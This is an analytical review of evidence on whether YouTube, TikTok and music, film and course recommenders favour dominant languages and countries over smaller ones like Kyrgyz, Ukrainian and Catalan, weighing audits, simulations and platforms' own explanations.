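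The sample can't show how much exposure recommendations gave each language, because it contains no small language for comparison and records views from every source, including searches and links from other websites. An earlier study by members of the same team estimated that 20.1% of YouTube's videos were in English at the end of 2022, followed by 7.6% in Hindi, 6.2% in Spanish and 4.2% in Russian. The rest were in other languages or in none, so a page full of English videos in a country where few people speak English would not simply reflect the catalogue.

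### Ukrainian viewers and their histories

In Ukraine, where many people understand both Ukrainian and Russian, journalists at the outlet Texty studied YouTube's recommendations to real users. *The Piggyback Trick* (Kulchynsky, Pastukh and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 205 volunteers who installed an application that recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended to them in the middle and end of summer 2023. The investigation was mainly about propaganda and misinformation, but it also compared languages.

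The more people watched in Russian, the more Russian recommendations they got, and the same was true of Ukrainian. Kulchynsky and colleagues described the relationship as almost linear. One participant, who preferred pro-Russian content, watched 153 videos in Russian and 15 in Ukrainian. None of the volunteers avoided Russian completely, so the researchers could not tell whether someone who watched only Ukrainian videos would still get Russian recommendations. It was also unclear how quickly recommendations would adapt when a person changed language.

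This agrees with the results for adult personas in Kyrgyzstan, whose recommendations also stayed in the language they had watched. But a straight line doesn't rule out a skew. If YouTube added ten percentage points of Russian to everyone's recommendations, people who watched 30% of their videos in Russian would get 40%, and people who watched 60% would get 70%, which is also a straight line. To detect a skew, researchers have to compare the share of Russian in each person's recommendations with the share in their viewing, as well as check that the two rise together.

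A match between viewing and recommendations also doesn't show which influences the other. Because of the feedback loop, YouTube might be following its users' tastes, users might be following its suggestions, or both. Even a volunteer who followed recommendations unusually often got only about one in five of his videos that way, which suggests that much of the volunteers' viewing came from their own searches, subscriptions and other routes. A modest influence could still add up over years.

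Viewing history can strongly outweigh the video on screen, as the same volunteer's records show. After he played a song from a little-known channel, YouTube offered 48 recommendations, only one of them in its music category. The others were about politics and the war, like much of what he had watched before. An established history in a smaller language could similarly keep that language in a viewer's recommendations, which fits the finding that a Kyrgyz-speaking parent's viewing helped a child on a shared device. But a history in another language would hinder a viewer trying to switch to the smaller one.

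A companion study in Poland, *Entertainment and the Anti-Ukrainian Bubble*, found that not knowing Russian was Poles' main protection against Russian-language content. Similarly, in the invented town, the two languages compete mainly for bilingual viewers. Speakers of smaller languages are often bilingual, so their recommendations are the most likely to shift towards the dominant language.

Ukrainians' habits have also changed since 2023. Interfax-Ukraine reported on a 2025 study, presented by the country's language commissioner, which found that the use of Ukrainian had risen by 19% on YouTube and 29% on TikTok. These figures describe content on the platforms and do not directly measure recommendations. But if viewing has shifted in the same way, a system that follows people's viewing histories should now recommend more Ukrainian content than it did to the 205 volunteers.

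### Catalan and Spanish

Most Catalan speakers also speak Spanish or French, so Catalan is a natural test of the same question. The closest measurement concerns Google's web search, not video. According to Argia, a Basque magazine, an alliance that promotes Catalan online analysed traffic to several organisations' websites and ran systematic searches from controlled computers. On sites with both Catalan and Spanish pages, the Catalan pages had lost visits, and the alliance concluded that Google had shifted towards Spanish. Search and recommendation use different systems, so this analysis can't replace an audit of YouTube or TikTok.

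Accent Obert's *LLISTA informe anual 2025* (2026) reports that views of the Catalan-language video and social media projects it tracks rose by 71.7% in a year, while posts rose by 31.3%. Views per post therefore grew by about 31%. Platforms were evidently not preventing Catalan content from reaching a larger audience, but the figures don't show whether Spanish content grew faster. Instagram accounted for 69% of the views, so the figures are weak evidence about YouTube. Views were also concentrated within Catalan, as the 16.5% of projects with more than 20,000 followers received 75% of them.

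Other research on Catalan examines why people choose one language over another. Tudela-Isanta and Milà-Garcia (2026) studied Catalan on TikTok and the streaming service Twitch, including the comments that video makers receive when they defend their use of the language. Citing earlier research by others, they describe Catalan as active on social media, but say people there see using it as a choice that draws attention. Fundació Irla (2025) argues that bilingual speakers of minority languages tend to watch and produce content in the majority language, which threatens the smaller one. If so, some of the imbalance would exist even with a neutral recommender. The foundation made this point as background to a study of ways to promote minority languages, and did not measure how much recommendations add to the imbalance.

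The available evidence on Spanish in the United States is more complaint than measurement. Enriquez (2024) argues in *The Algorithmic Divide* that platforms design their algorithms for English speakers and serve Spanish speakers poorly. The essay draws on interviews and a comparison of the feeds Twitter showed a new English-speaking user and a new Spanish-speaking user in 2021. The English feed contained more material from reliable organisations, and from a wider range of them. Two feeds on one text-based platform can't establish a general pattern, and the difference may partly reflect a shortage of Spanish-language news, which Enriquez also describes. Spanish is also a dominant language in much of the world, so a Spanish-language video that is at a disadvantage in Texas may be favoured in Catalonia.

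Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), a larger investigation, used data from thousands of volunteers over ten months. It reported that people in countries where English is not the main language were far more likely to encounter disturbing videos, but it did not measure which languages people were shown. A platform could recommend plenty of videos in a smaller language and still serve its speakers badly if it checks those videos less carefully.

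Indigenous communities elsewhere have voiced fears like those of the parents in Bishkek. Escher and colleagues cite press reports and interviews about these fears, including an article on Māori efforts to protect their language from large technology companies. They wrote that no earlier algorithmic audit had assessed how platforms spread Indigenous content. The fears are evidence of what communities value and what they notice in their children's viewing. To test whether recommendations contribute to what they notice, researchers would need to record what a platform offers viewers who choose the smaller language, as the Kyrgyz audit did.

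## Do recommendations favour music, films and courses from dominant countries?

In tests of music, film and course recommenders, large producing countries often get more than their share of recommendations. But the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the algorithm, the audience and the baseline. In most of these tests, researchers ran standard algorithms on records of what people had played or rated, so the results show what those algorithms would recommend, not what Spotify or Netflix actually recommends. The researchers also sorted items by the country of the artist, producer or teacher, which is not the same as sorting them by language.

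### What Last.fm users play and what algorithms suggest

*Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns* (Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) analysed 14.6 million listening records from 2018 and 2019. The records came from about 13,000 users of Last.fm, a website that logs what people play on other services and devices. The study took each artist's country from MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia. US artists accounted for 39.6% of the listening. Americans gave over 60% of their listening to US artists, and the British had the next highest domestic share, at about 30%. Finns played a lot of domestic music and relatively little from the US.

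The researchers then trained two algorithms on samples of these data and compared each user's top ten recommendations with what that user had played. ItemKNN suggests tracks that share listeners with the ones a user already plays. NeuMF uses a neural network to score embeddings of users and tracks. In each of the 19 countries other than the US, NeuMF's recommendations contained a larger share of US music than users' listening did, and a smaller share of domestic music. In Germany, for example, US artists made up about 40% of users' listening but about 50% of NeuMF's recommendations. ItemKNN kept the average US share close to its actual level. It also recommended a considerably larger share of domestic music to users in Japan, Turkey, Italy and Finland than they had played. Both algorithms were trained on the same data, so the popularity of American music can't by itself explain the skew.

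### A hundred rounds of recommendations

That comparison covered a single round. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues simulated 100 rounds in *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (2024), using 2.29 million Last.fm interactions between 11,776 users and about 100,000 tracks. As in the film simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, each simulated user picked one recommendation per round, and the model then retrained on the data with those picks added. Each list held ten tracks the user had not yet played. Users were about 2.5 times as likely to pick the top track as the tenth.

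At the start, local music (music by artists from the user's own country) made up 18% of the average user's listening. The table shows how much each share had changed after 100 rounds, relative to that starting point. The "Most popular" baseline recommends the most played tracks that each user has not yet heard. MultiVAE compresses a user's history and reconstructs it, and LightGCN passes information along the links between users and tracks.

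| Model | Local music recommended | US music recommended | Local music in profiles | US music in profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | −47.5% | +15.6% | −22.5% | +19.5% |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% | −19.5% | +7.6% |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% | −10.5% | +2.6% |
| Bayesian Personalized Ranking | −6.6% | +3.5% | −7.0% | +3.7% |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | +0.5% | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +4.8% | +2.1% | +2.2% |

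These changes are relative, so NeuMF's −39.7% means that local music fell from 18% to about 11% of recommendations. LightGCN's changes were not statistically significant, and neither were ItemKNN's changes in local music.

The averages understate how much the local share of profiles fell outside the United States. They include American users, whose local music is US music and whose profiles hardly changed. Americans made up 13% of the sample, and if 60% of their listening was to US artists, they accounted for about 8 of the 18 percentage points of local listening. With NeuMF, the local share of profiles fell by 19.5% overall, but by between 23% and 67% in 13 of the 14 other countries with separate results. The exception was the United Kingdom, where it fell by 6%.

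The share of local music fell in more countries than the share of US music rose, so Lesota and colleagues inferred that tracks from other foreign countries were gradually replacing local ones. This is hard to judge because the percentages are relative to each share's starting size. With MultiVAE, the local share of Dutch profiles fell by 36% and the US share rose by only 4%. If Dutch users had started with 5% local and 45% US music, both changes would be about 2 percentage points, and US music could account for the whole loss.

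### Matching popularity without matching country

Researchers call a recommender calibrated if its recommendations match the mix in a user's own history. The simulation measured departures from this match with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares a user's original mix $H$ with the later mix $H^*$:

$$JSD=\frac12\sum_c H(c)\log_2\frac{2H(c)}{H(c)+H^*(c)}+\frac12\sum_c H^*(c)\log_2\frac{2H^*(c)}{H(c)+H^*(c)}$$

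It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The categories $c$ were local, US and other for country, and high, medium and low for popularity.

ItemKNN stayed closest to users' original mix of popular and obscure tracks, but it moved further from their mix of countries than any other personalised model. Its average divergence was 0.124, compared with 0.077 for LightGCN. Only the popularity baseline diverged more, at 0.128. This seems to contradict the table, where ItemKNN barely changed the average share of local music.

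Large changes for individual users probably cancelled each other out in the average. Suppose two Finns each play half Finnish and half foreign music. After the simulation, Finnish music makes up 80% of one profile and 20% of the other. The average is still 50%, but each profile has a divergence of about 0.07 from its starting point. An average share can therefore seem fine even when many people get a mix they didn't choose.

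Popularity is also a poor guide to where a track comes from. If a moderately popular Swedish song replaces a moderately popular Finnish one, the country mix changes while the popularity mix stays the same. A track can also be a hit in one country but obscure across the whole data set. In *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures*, Bauer and Schedl (2019) analysed about 800 million listening events from 47 countries and found substantial differences between countries in how people listened to the most popular artists. A recommender that matches a listener's taste for worldwide popularity may still miss their taste for national stars.

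### Did Finnish listeners lose most?

With every model in the simulation, either Japanese or Italian users diverged more from their original mix of countries than Finnish users did, although Finland is the summary's example of the less represented countries whose users suffer most in the long term. Finnish users' divergence was still high. With NeuMF, the local share of their profiles fell by 35%, compared with 40% in France, 57% in Italy and 67% in Japan. With ItemKNN, the Finnish share rose by 16%, but this change was not statistically significant.

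Finnish listening habits may explain part of the mismatch. Finnish users started with more domestic music and less US music than average, so a model that pulls everyone towards the average mix would move them further. Thin data on Finnish music is a less convincing explanation. The sample contained about as many Finnish tracks as Brazilian ones, and the Finnish tracks had more plays each, yet Brazilians had a lower divergence with all six models. Lesota and colleagues suggested that Brazilians benefited because the data included more of them, 1,064 users against 420 Finns.

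The length of people's listening histories may also matter. Most models had their highest divergences in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy, the five countries with the fewest recorded interactions per user. Users averaged 143 interactions in Japan and 188 in Finland, compared with 239 in the Netherlands. The 100 simulated choices therefore made up about 41% of a typical Japanese profile by the end of the simulation, but only 29% of a Dutch one. Some of the difference between countries could come from these shorter histories rather than from worse recommendations. But history length can't explain why Finns fared worse than Swedes, whose histories were almost as short.

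### The same algorithms on Deezer

Last.fm attracts music enthusiasts, whose listening may not be typical. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2022 comparison with data from the streaming service Deezer, where some of the team worked. They used about 4 million streams from March 2019 by 30,000 randomly chosen users, 10,000 each in France, Germany and Brazil.

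Deezer's users played much more local music than Last.fm's. In Brazil, the share of local music was 2.5 times as high on Deezer. In France, Last.fm's top ten consisted mostly of older songs in English by bands such as Portishead and Radiohead, while Deezer's consisted of recent releases, many of them French rap.

The direction of the skew also changed with the dataset. With the original settings, both NeuMF and ItemKNN recommended more local music to Deezer users than those users had played, whereas on Last.fm, NeuMF had recommended less than users had played in all three countries. Training a separate model for each country or changing the number of recommended tracks could also reverse the result. When trained only on French Last.fm users, NeuMF favoured local music in some runs and did the opposite in others because of randomness in its training.

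The results also depended on how a local artist was defined. An artist born in one country may build a career in another, so Deezer keeps one label for country of origin and another for country of activity. In Germany, NeuMF recommended too little local music under the activity label and too much under the origin label. In France, local music made up 34% of labelled streams under the origin label, 38% under the MusicBrainz label and 50% under the activity label.

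Many tracks had no country label. MusicBrainz covered only 38% of Brazilian streams, and 38% of those, or 14% of all streams, were of Brazilian music. The true share could lie anywhere between 14% and 76%, depending on how many of the unlabelled streams were of Brazilian music. The Last.fm studies left out tracks without a country, which could distort their results if annotators neglect less famous local artists.

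These findings undermine any general claim that collaborative filtering suppresses local music, but they don't show that Deezer promotes it. Matrosova and colleagues tested standard algorithms, not Deezer's own recommender. Their listening records also included streams that Deezer had recommended, so the records didn't reflect only users' own choices.

### Local charts and American recommendations in France

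Records of what led to each stream come closer to showing what a real service does. *A geographical bias in a music streaming market* (Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues, 2024) uses six months of records from 2019, covering about 15 million streams by 5,500 French subscribers to a large European service. Algorithmic recommendations led to 19.2% of the streams, and playlists from the service or record companies to 4.4%. Users chose the rest through searches or their own playlists.

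US songs got a larger share of their streams from algorithmic recommendations than French songs did, and a smaller share from users' own choices. The difference was greatest for US songs more than ten years old, and it did not appear for the playlists. This suggests that the algorithms played American music more than users would have chosen to. But some of the gap could arise because people rely on recommendations for some kinds of music more than others. For instance, they may search for a new French single by name but let the service pick familiar oldies.

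Lumeau and colleagues also analysed 36 weeks of French streaming and download sales from 2017, and the charts gave a different impression. The table shows how the streams divided between French and US artists, with chart songs defined as the most popular 1%.

| Songs streamed in France | French artists | US artists |
|---|---|---|
| Chart songs | 55.0% | 15.5% |
| Songs outside the charts | 42.3% | 27.0% |
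| Songs less than two years old | 56.1% | 16.9% |
| Songs more than ten years old | 27.6% | 38.7% |

New songs made up 81% of chart streams but only 37% of streams outside the charts. Charts therefore mostly reflect new music, where French artists are strong, while a recommender can draw on decades of music in which American artists are stronger. Older songs also have longer records of who plays them, which may make them easier for an algorithm to recommend.

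Streaming seemed to favour old American songs. Relative to French songs, American songs from the back catalogue had a 34% higher market share in streams than in downloads. But streaming services count every play, while a download counts only once, no matter how often its owner listens to it. Heavy repeat listening could therefore produce the same result without recommendations, which is why the data on how streams began are needed.

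Charts can become more local even if recommendations do not. Suppose users choose 80% of streams themselves and the service recommends the other 20%. If the local share of chosen streams rises from 50% to 60% while the local share of recommended streams stays at 35%, the overall local share rises from 47% to 55%. However, the gap between the local shares of chosen and recommended streams widens from 15 to 25 percentage points.

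Several studies that Lumeau and colleagues review found that local music was gaining. Ferreira and Waldfogel found that the average local share of weekly charts in 22 countries grew from 50% in the 1980s to 70% in 2007, before streaming took over. Researchers at Spotify found that listeners across 79 countries increasingly chose local music between 2014 and 2019. In *Cultural Divergence in popular music*, Bello and Garcia (2021) likewise reported that listening on Spotify was becoming more diverse across countries. But a study of Spotify charts in 17 countries in 2014 and 2015 found that local music did worse on Spotify than in other sales channels, and that the music that gained came from small countries, not the US.

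A rise in local listening on a streaming service doesn't show that its recommender caused the rise. Ferreira and Waldfogel credited an earlier increase mainly to digitisation and country-specific music television channels, and to a lesser extent to radio quotas.

### Films and books

Evidence on film recommendations comes mainly from old rating data. Gómez, Boratto and Salamó added the continent of production to the MovieLens-1M film ratings and to Book-Crossing, a set of 356,000 book ratings (*Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, 2022). North American films made up 69% of the films and received 77% of the film ratings. For books, the shares were 90% and 93%.

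People rated American films and books more often than others but didn't score them higher. US films averaged 3.56 out of 5 and other films 3.61, while US books averaged 4.38 out of 10 and other books 4.43. But people mostly rate things they chose to watch or read, so similar averages don't show that a typical viewer would enjoy a randomly chosen non-US film as much as a US one.

Most algorithms gave US films more than their share of recommendations. Some matrix factorisation methods did the opposite, apparently because they learned tastes that spanned countries. With books, where the data was more imbalanced, these methods did not favour the rest of the world.

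The available figures for television concern catalogues. A study by Aguiar and Waldfogel, cited by Lumeau and colleagues, found that US titles dominated Netflix's catalogues in small markets, although their advantage was small compared with the one they had in cinemas. A mostly American catalogue limits what Netflix can recommend in those countries, but it doesn't show how Netflix ranks the local titles it has.

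### Online courses

Recommendations can also affect which teachers find students. *The Winner Takes it All* (2021) reports that recommenders trained on data from an online course platform gave US teachers more exposure than their share of the data warranted. Gómez, Shui Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to six continents in *Enabling Cross-continent Provider Fairness in Educational Recommender Systems*. Their cleaned data contained 12,472 courses and almost 1.3 million ratings by 298,644 learners.

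The table compares each continent's share of courses and ratings with its share of the top 20 recommendations from two algorithms. The recommendation shares are calculated from the gaps that the study reports.

| Teachers' continent | Courses | Ratings | Recommended by popularity | Recommended by ItemKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 52.7% | 58.0% | 71.6% | 58.4% |
| Europe | 19.7% | 18.1% | 14.2% | 18.7% |
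| Asia | 10.4% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| South America | 7.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Africa | 5.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 8.1% |

Recommending the most popular courses to everyone excluded all African and South American teachers. ItemKNN, the most accurate algorithm tested, was far less extreme. It gave North America only 0.4 percentage points more than its share of ratings, but 5.7 points more than its share of courses.

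The choice of baseline matters even more for Asia. ItemKNN gave Asian teachers 6.4 points less than their share of courses, but only 1.2 points less than their share of ratings, so most of the shortfall was already in the ratings. But if the platform's earlier recommendations influenced which courses people took, a ratings baseline would treat that older skew as neutral. Random recommendations matched the catalogue almost perfectly but were the least accurate.

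### Country, language and culture

The course data show why a course's country can't be used as a proxy for its language. Oceania's share of ratings was larger than its share of courses, which Gómez and colleagues attributed to its teachers working mostly in English. Spanish did not draw learners to courses from other continents in the same way. Learners in Spain who took courses in Spanish mainly chose ones from Spain, and South Americans mainly chose South American ones. A recommender could therefore give a Peruvian learner only Spanish-language courses and still recommend too few by Peruvian teachers.

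The two measures also give different results for music. Of the ten songs that French users played most on Deezer, seven were by French artists and six were in French, but only five were both. David Guetta's "Say My Name" counts as an English-language song by a French artist, while "Tout oublier" is a French-language song by the Belgian singer Angèle. Chart studies that count artists' nationalities can't show that music in the national language has gained, because domestic artists could take over a chart while singing more in English.

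Culture is even harder to measure. Lesota and colleagues warned that an artist's country is only a weak indicator of culture, and that instrumental music has no language to record. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) proposed that human editors who answer to a wider community choose the categories, such as films by Indigenous directors. Their measure, commonality, captures how far recommendations familiarise a whole population with a chosen category.

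Commonality differs from an average share. Suppose two services each devote 10% of their recommendations to such films, but one shows them to everybody and the other only to the tenth of users who already watch them. The average share is the same for both, but their commonality scores differ. In tests on films, music and books, commonality did not correlate with existing measures of accuracy, diversity or fairness. Its results depend on which categories the editors choose, so people who disagree about what belongs to a culture could reach different verdicts on the same recommendations.

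## How have platforms and their engineers explained what gets recommended?

YouTube did not respond when WIRED asked about the Kyrgyz audit. YouTube and TikTok have both explained their recommendations in general terms, and some of these explanations concern language, country and popularity, but none is a reply to the audit. YouTube published its longest explanation five years before the audit, and it wrote many of its help pages for video makers who want more views.

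Platforms and their critics have offered four main explanations for a language skew. A platform may be following what viewers watch. It may have fewer suitable videos in smaller languages. It may have less evidence about videos that few people have seen. It may also misjudge which languages a person understands or where they are. Several of these can be true at once, but each leads to different expectations about what a given person will see.

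### Following the audience

Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, gave the company's longest account in a blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). He wrote that in 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same page of the most viewed ones, so someone who mostly watched cooking videos might get the latest sport and music. Few people watched videos from that page, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. YouTube then built a system that compares each person's habits with those of similar viewers.

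That history is an answer to the claim that YouTube shows everyone the same hits, but popularity can still matter within groups of similar people. YouTube tells video makers that its algorithm follows the audience. It personalises recommendations using signals that include the languages a person watches and what is popular among similar audiences. In the invented town, a viewer who watches only B videos is most similar to other people who watch B videos, and so gets B hits. A bilingual viewer is most similar to other bilingual viewers, who watch A hits as well.

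YouTube has also changed which viewer behaviour it follows. According to Goodrow's post for YouTube, views fell by 20% as soon as the company added watch time to its recommendations, and it accepted the loss. Later it began asking people to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Most viewings get no rating, so YouTube uses a model trained on the ratings it has to predict the missing ones, and engineers check the model against ratings held back from training.

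Goodrow did not say how accurate these predictions are in different languages. If one held-back answer in a thousand concerned a Kyrgyz video, the model could get every one wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Todd Beaupré of YouTube, quoted by Search Engine Journal, said the company used the surveys to learn how people feel about the time they spend, as well as what they do.

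In its *Search & discovery tips* for video makers, YouTube describes performance mostly in rates and averages. It looks at whether people choose a video when it appears, how long they stay, what percentage they watch and whether they say they enjoyed it. By these measures, a small potential audience does not count directly against a video. YouTube also names factors outside a video maker's control, including worldwide interest in the topic and competition from other channels, and warns that a video with good figures may still be shown less if competing videos do better.

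YouTube's warning does not mention language, but videos in different languages compete mainly for bilingual viewers, as in the invented town. The same rule therefore puts more pressure on a language whose speakers are mostly bilingual, even though it isn't designed to favour any language.

PPC Land's *YouTube finds no link between upload breaks and view counts* reports that three YouTube help documents mention hundreds of ranking signals but don't give their relative weights or describe any as decisive. Outsiders therefore can't use the published descriptions to calculate how YouTube would rank a Kyrgyz video against a Russian one.

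### How shared viewing sorts videos by language

In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, Goodrow described a map of videos that YouTube builds by collaborative filtering and calls the related graph. Videos that many people watch close together in time are near each other on the map. He said the map groups videos by language, although "we didn't even have to think about language".

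He illustrated this with a researcher who doubted that YouTube could serve bilingual people well. She searched for an academic topic in English, opened a video and got English suggestions beside it, so she concluded that YouTube had classified her as speaking only English. But when she then searched for a baklava recipe in Turkish and opened a video, the suggestions were in Turkish.

The example shows that YouTube can keep two languages apart for one person, but it is an easy test because she had already chosen the language each time by searching. YouTube says that the video on screen is the main signal for what to play next, while the home page relies mainly on watch history. She could therefore get well-matched suggestions beside a Turkish video and still find few Turkish videos on her home page.

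Many English speakers also don't know Turkish, and many Turkish speakers don't know English. These people are much of the reason the two languages are separate on the map. Suppose the 100 people in the town who understand only B learn A, so that 600 people are now bilingual and 400 understand only A. As before, everyone watches each video they understand with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Two B videos then share an average of $600\times0.1\times0.1=6$ viewers, and so do an A video and a B video. Raw counts of shared viewers would no longer place a B video closer to other B videos than to A videos.

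Dividing the actual overlap in viewers by the overlap expected by chance restores some of the separation. Each B video has 60 viewers and each A video has 100, so chance alone would give two B videos 3.6 shared viewers, and an A video and a B video 6. The ratio of actual to expected overlap is 1.67 for two B videos and 1 for an A video and a B video. The map can therefore still group B videos together, but this now depends on how engineers count shared viewers.

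People's habits can also help keep languages separate. Goodrow's map links videos watched close together, and many bilingual people stick to one language for a given activity, as the researcher did when cooking. When someone watches several Turkish recipe videos in a row, the map links those videos to one another, even if the same person watches English lectures the next day. But children who switch between Russian, English and wordless cartoons in one sitting would create links between videos in different languages.

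In the same interview, Goodrow gave a possible reason why ambiguous searches in Kyrgyzstan return Russian videos. YouTube's search first matches the query to words in video titles. It also uses records of how often people watched each video after making the same search. These records can separate Kyrgyz from Russian when a title is spelled the same in both languages and word matching can't. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who type "Гарри Поттер" (Harry Potter) understand Russian but not Kyrgyz. Russian videos would then get most of the views after that search, and a person in Bishkek would see those videos first. Goodrow did not say whether YouTube keeps separate records for each country, which would reduce the effect.

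YouTube has sometimes used language directly to choose videos, rather than relying on shared viewing. In *YouTube to show more local language*, Gordon (2016) announced that the company would identify each Indian user's preferred language from nine options, including Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, and show more videos in it on the home page. YouTube inferred this preference from the user's interface language, watch history and location. It also made separate lists of trending videos by language, so that someone who preferred Tamil would see what was popular among Tamil speakers.

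Gordon, a product manager, expected first-time users to notice the change most, which makes sense because they have no viewing history to compare with other people's. He also acknowledged that YouTube might pick the wrong language, in which case the user could change the language setting or watch more videos in the right language until the system gradually corrected itself. The second remedy requires finding videos that the home page hasn't shown, which is easier for an adult who can search in Tamil than for a small child who taps on pictures.

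The announcement included no measurements of how well the change worked, but it does show that YouTube could choose to identify languages and act on them. However, all nine languages have tens of millions of speakers, so the company had more data and a stronger commercial reason to act than it has for Kyrgyz.

### What the settings change

The companies' own descriptions give little reason to expect that selecting Kyrgyz in a menu will bring a viewer more Kyrgyz videos. The table compares the main settings.

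| Setting | What it changes | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube location | Recommendations, trending videos and news | Yes, according to YouTube |
| YouTube site language | Text on the site, some titles and voice search | Not listed among its effects |
| YouTube preferred languages | Dubbed audio, translated titles and descriptions | None, according to YouTube's *Watch videos in your preferred language* |
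| TikTok language and country | Included among many ranking factors | Lower weight than users' own reactions, according to TikTok |

The menu for preferred languages deals with a newer problem, unwanted dubbing. YouTube now dubs many videos automatically, and people who understand the original have complained about getting the dubbed version. PPC Land's *YouTube auto dubbing tops 6m daily viewers expands to 27 languages* reports that YouTube tries to start with the original audio for viewers who understand it, but sometimes guesses wrong. YouTube's guess can also override a viewer's language setting. In an example from YouTube's *Check translated videos*, a viewer who switches to English may still get a French video in its original form, even if an English translation exists, because their behaviour suggests that they also know French.

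These pages show that YouTube can be wrong about which languages a person understands. They are only indirect evidence about whether the home page is skewed, because they concern which version of a video YouTube plays, not which videos it recommends. Dubbing could also make skew harder to measure. If YouTube recommends a Russian cartoon with a Kyrgyz soundtrack, auditors would have to decide whether to count the language of the upload or the language the child hears.

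Location matters more. YouTube tailors the home page, the feed of Shorts and YouTube Music to a person's general area, which it estimates from their internet address and, where available, a saved home or work address or the device itself. Each area covers more than three square kilometres and contains at least 1,000 users. That seems precise enough to distinguish Bishkek from the village of Kochkor, 200 kilometres away, but in the Kyrgyz audit new users in the two places got similar pages. YouTube may have known where these users were but found country-wide viewing a better guide, or it may have had too few viewers around Kochkor to learn from.

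Another possible error is that YouTube sets a user's location to the United States when it can't find their country, according to an older version of its settings page. That probably didn't happen in the audit, because the home pages in Bishkek contained more Kyrgyz and Russian videos than English ones, but it could affect users elsewhere.

### TikTok and signals with little weight

In a post explaining its feed, TikTok says it gives language and country settings low weight because users don't actively express them as preferences. A phone may come with a language already selected, for instance. TikTok treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest and being in the same country as the video's maker as a weak one. A later version of the post, TikTok (2023), repeats the statement about settings.

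A weak signal can decide the order of recommendations when stronger ones are missing. Suppose a platform scores each video by adding the user's known interest in it, from 0 to 10, and 1 point if it comes from the user's country. For a regular user, a video with an interest score of 7 ranks above one with a 4, wherever each comes from. For a new user, every interest score is 0, so the single point puts all domestic videos on top. This would help explain why a sock-puppet audit of TikTok, whose simulated users had short histories, found clear effects of location even though the company describes country as a minor factor.

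TikTok invites new users to choose interests such as pets or travel. Those who skip this step get what the company calls a "generalized feed of popular videos" until they start reacting to videos. The company doesn't say whether it measures popularity in the user's country, among speakers of the user's language or worldwide. For a new user in Ljubljana, the measure used could determine whether the first videos are in Slovenian or English, and the user's reactions to those videos then shape later recommendations.

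In the same post, TikTok says that neither follower counts nor an account's earlier successes are direct factors in ranking, but acknowledges that accounts with more followers are likely to get more views. Both statements can be true, because a larger following can give the system more views to learn from even if the ranking formula ignores follower counts. If 10% of followers watch a new video on the first day, an account with 50,000 followers gets 5,000 views from them, while an account with 500 gets 50.

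In a general introduction to its system, TikTok lists impartiality towards content and respect for local contexts and cultural norms among its principles. Treating individual videos impartially does not guarantee equal results across languages. A platform that uses the same model to rank every video by predicted interaction is impartial in one sense, but its predictions may still be worse for a language with little data.

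### What the explanations predict

The four explanations are easier to tell apart when applied to particular viewers, as in the table.

| Explanation | New users | Bilingual users | People who choose the smaller language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform follows viewers | What people in the area usually watch | A mix close to their own viewing | More of that language for as long as they keep watching it |
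| The catalogue is uneven | More of the language with more suitable videos | The larger language on topics where the smaller has little | Plenty on well-supplied topics, other languages elsewhere |
| Popular videos have more evidence | Established hits | The better-known video when two suit them equally well | That language's hits, with few new or obscure videos |
| The platform misjudges language or location | The wrong language until their behaviour corrects it | Mistakes when a title or search fits both languages | Mistakes that clear up after unmistakable signals |

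The explanation that recommendations follow viewers is the hardest of these to refute, because almost any recommendation reflects what somebody has watched. It makes a firm prediction only about people with a clear viewing history. The simulated Kyrgyz adults fit that prediction because they kept getting Kyrgyz videos, but the simulated Kyrgyz children's recommendations drifted away from Kyrgyz. That drift fits only if YouTube was following the children's taste for cartoons and not their choice of language. Anyone who argues this would need to explain why matching one part of a child's behaviour is enough to count as following the child.

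Escher and colleagues argued against the catalogue explanation because, if supply determined recommendations, most of the videos recommended in Kyrgyzstan would be in English, the most common language of uploads. This argument works against a system that picks videos at random from the worldwide catalogue, but no platform claims to work that way. Recommenders pick from videos that similar people have watched, and in Kyrgyzstan those are more likely to be in Russian than in English. The relevant supply is therefore the number of videos that suit a particular child in a particular place, which is much harder to count than uploads.

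A platform could test whether too little viewing data or a wrong guess about viewers' languages is holding back videos in a smaller language. If a video ranks low only because few people have seen it, showing it a few thousand more times to people who understand the language should raise its ranking. If the platform has misjudged a viewer, asking which languages they understand should immediately change their recommendations. Neither step would help much if viewers with an equal chance to watch videos in either language still preferred the larger one.

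### Explaining a skew and justifying it

Escher and colleagues argue that if engineers traced the whole Kyrgyz result to one of these causes, that would explain why YouTube recommends Russian videos to a Kyrgyz child but would not justify it. They describe ranking as a way for a private company to impose its own scale of relevance on the world, and point out that the company could have designed the ranking differently.

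Neither explaining how a skew arises nor measuring it can by itself show whether the skew is acceptable, so critics need a further premise about what viewers or communities are owed. They could hold YouTube to its own stated aim of helping each viewer find videos they want to watch. YouTube fails by that standard when a child asks for Kyrgyz cartoons and gets fewer and fewer of them, whatever one thinks about empire. Critics could also argue that a people has a claim to keep its language visible to its children. That claim would still apply if every child happily chose Russian, but it needs more defence.

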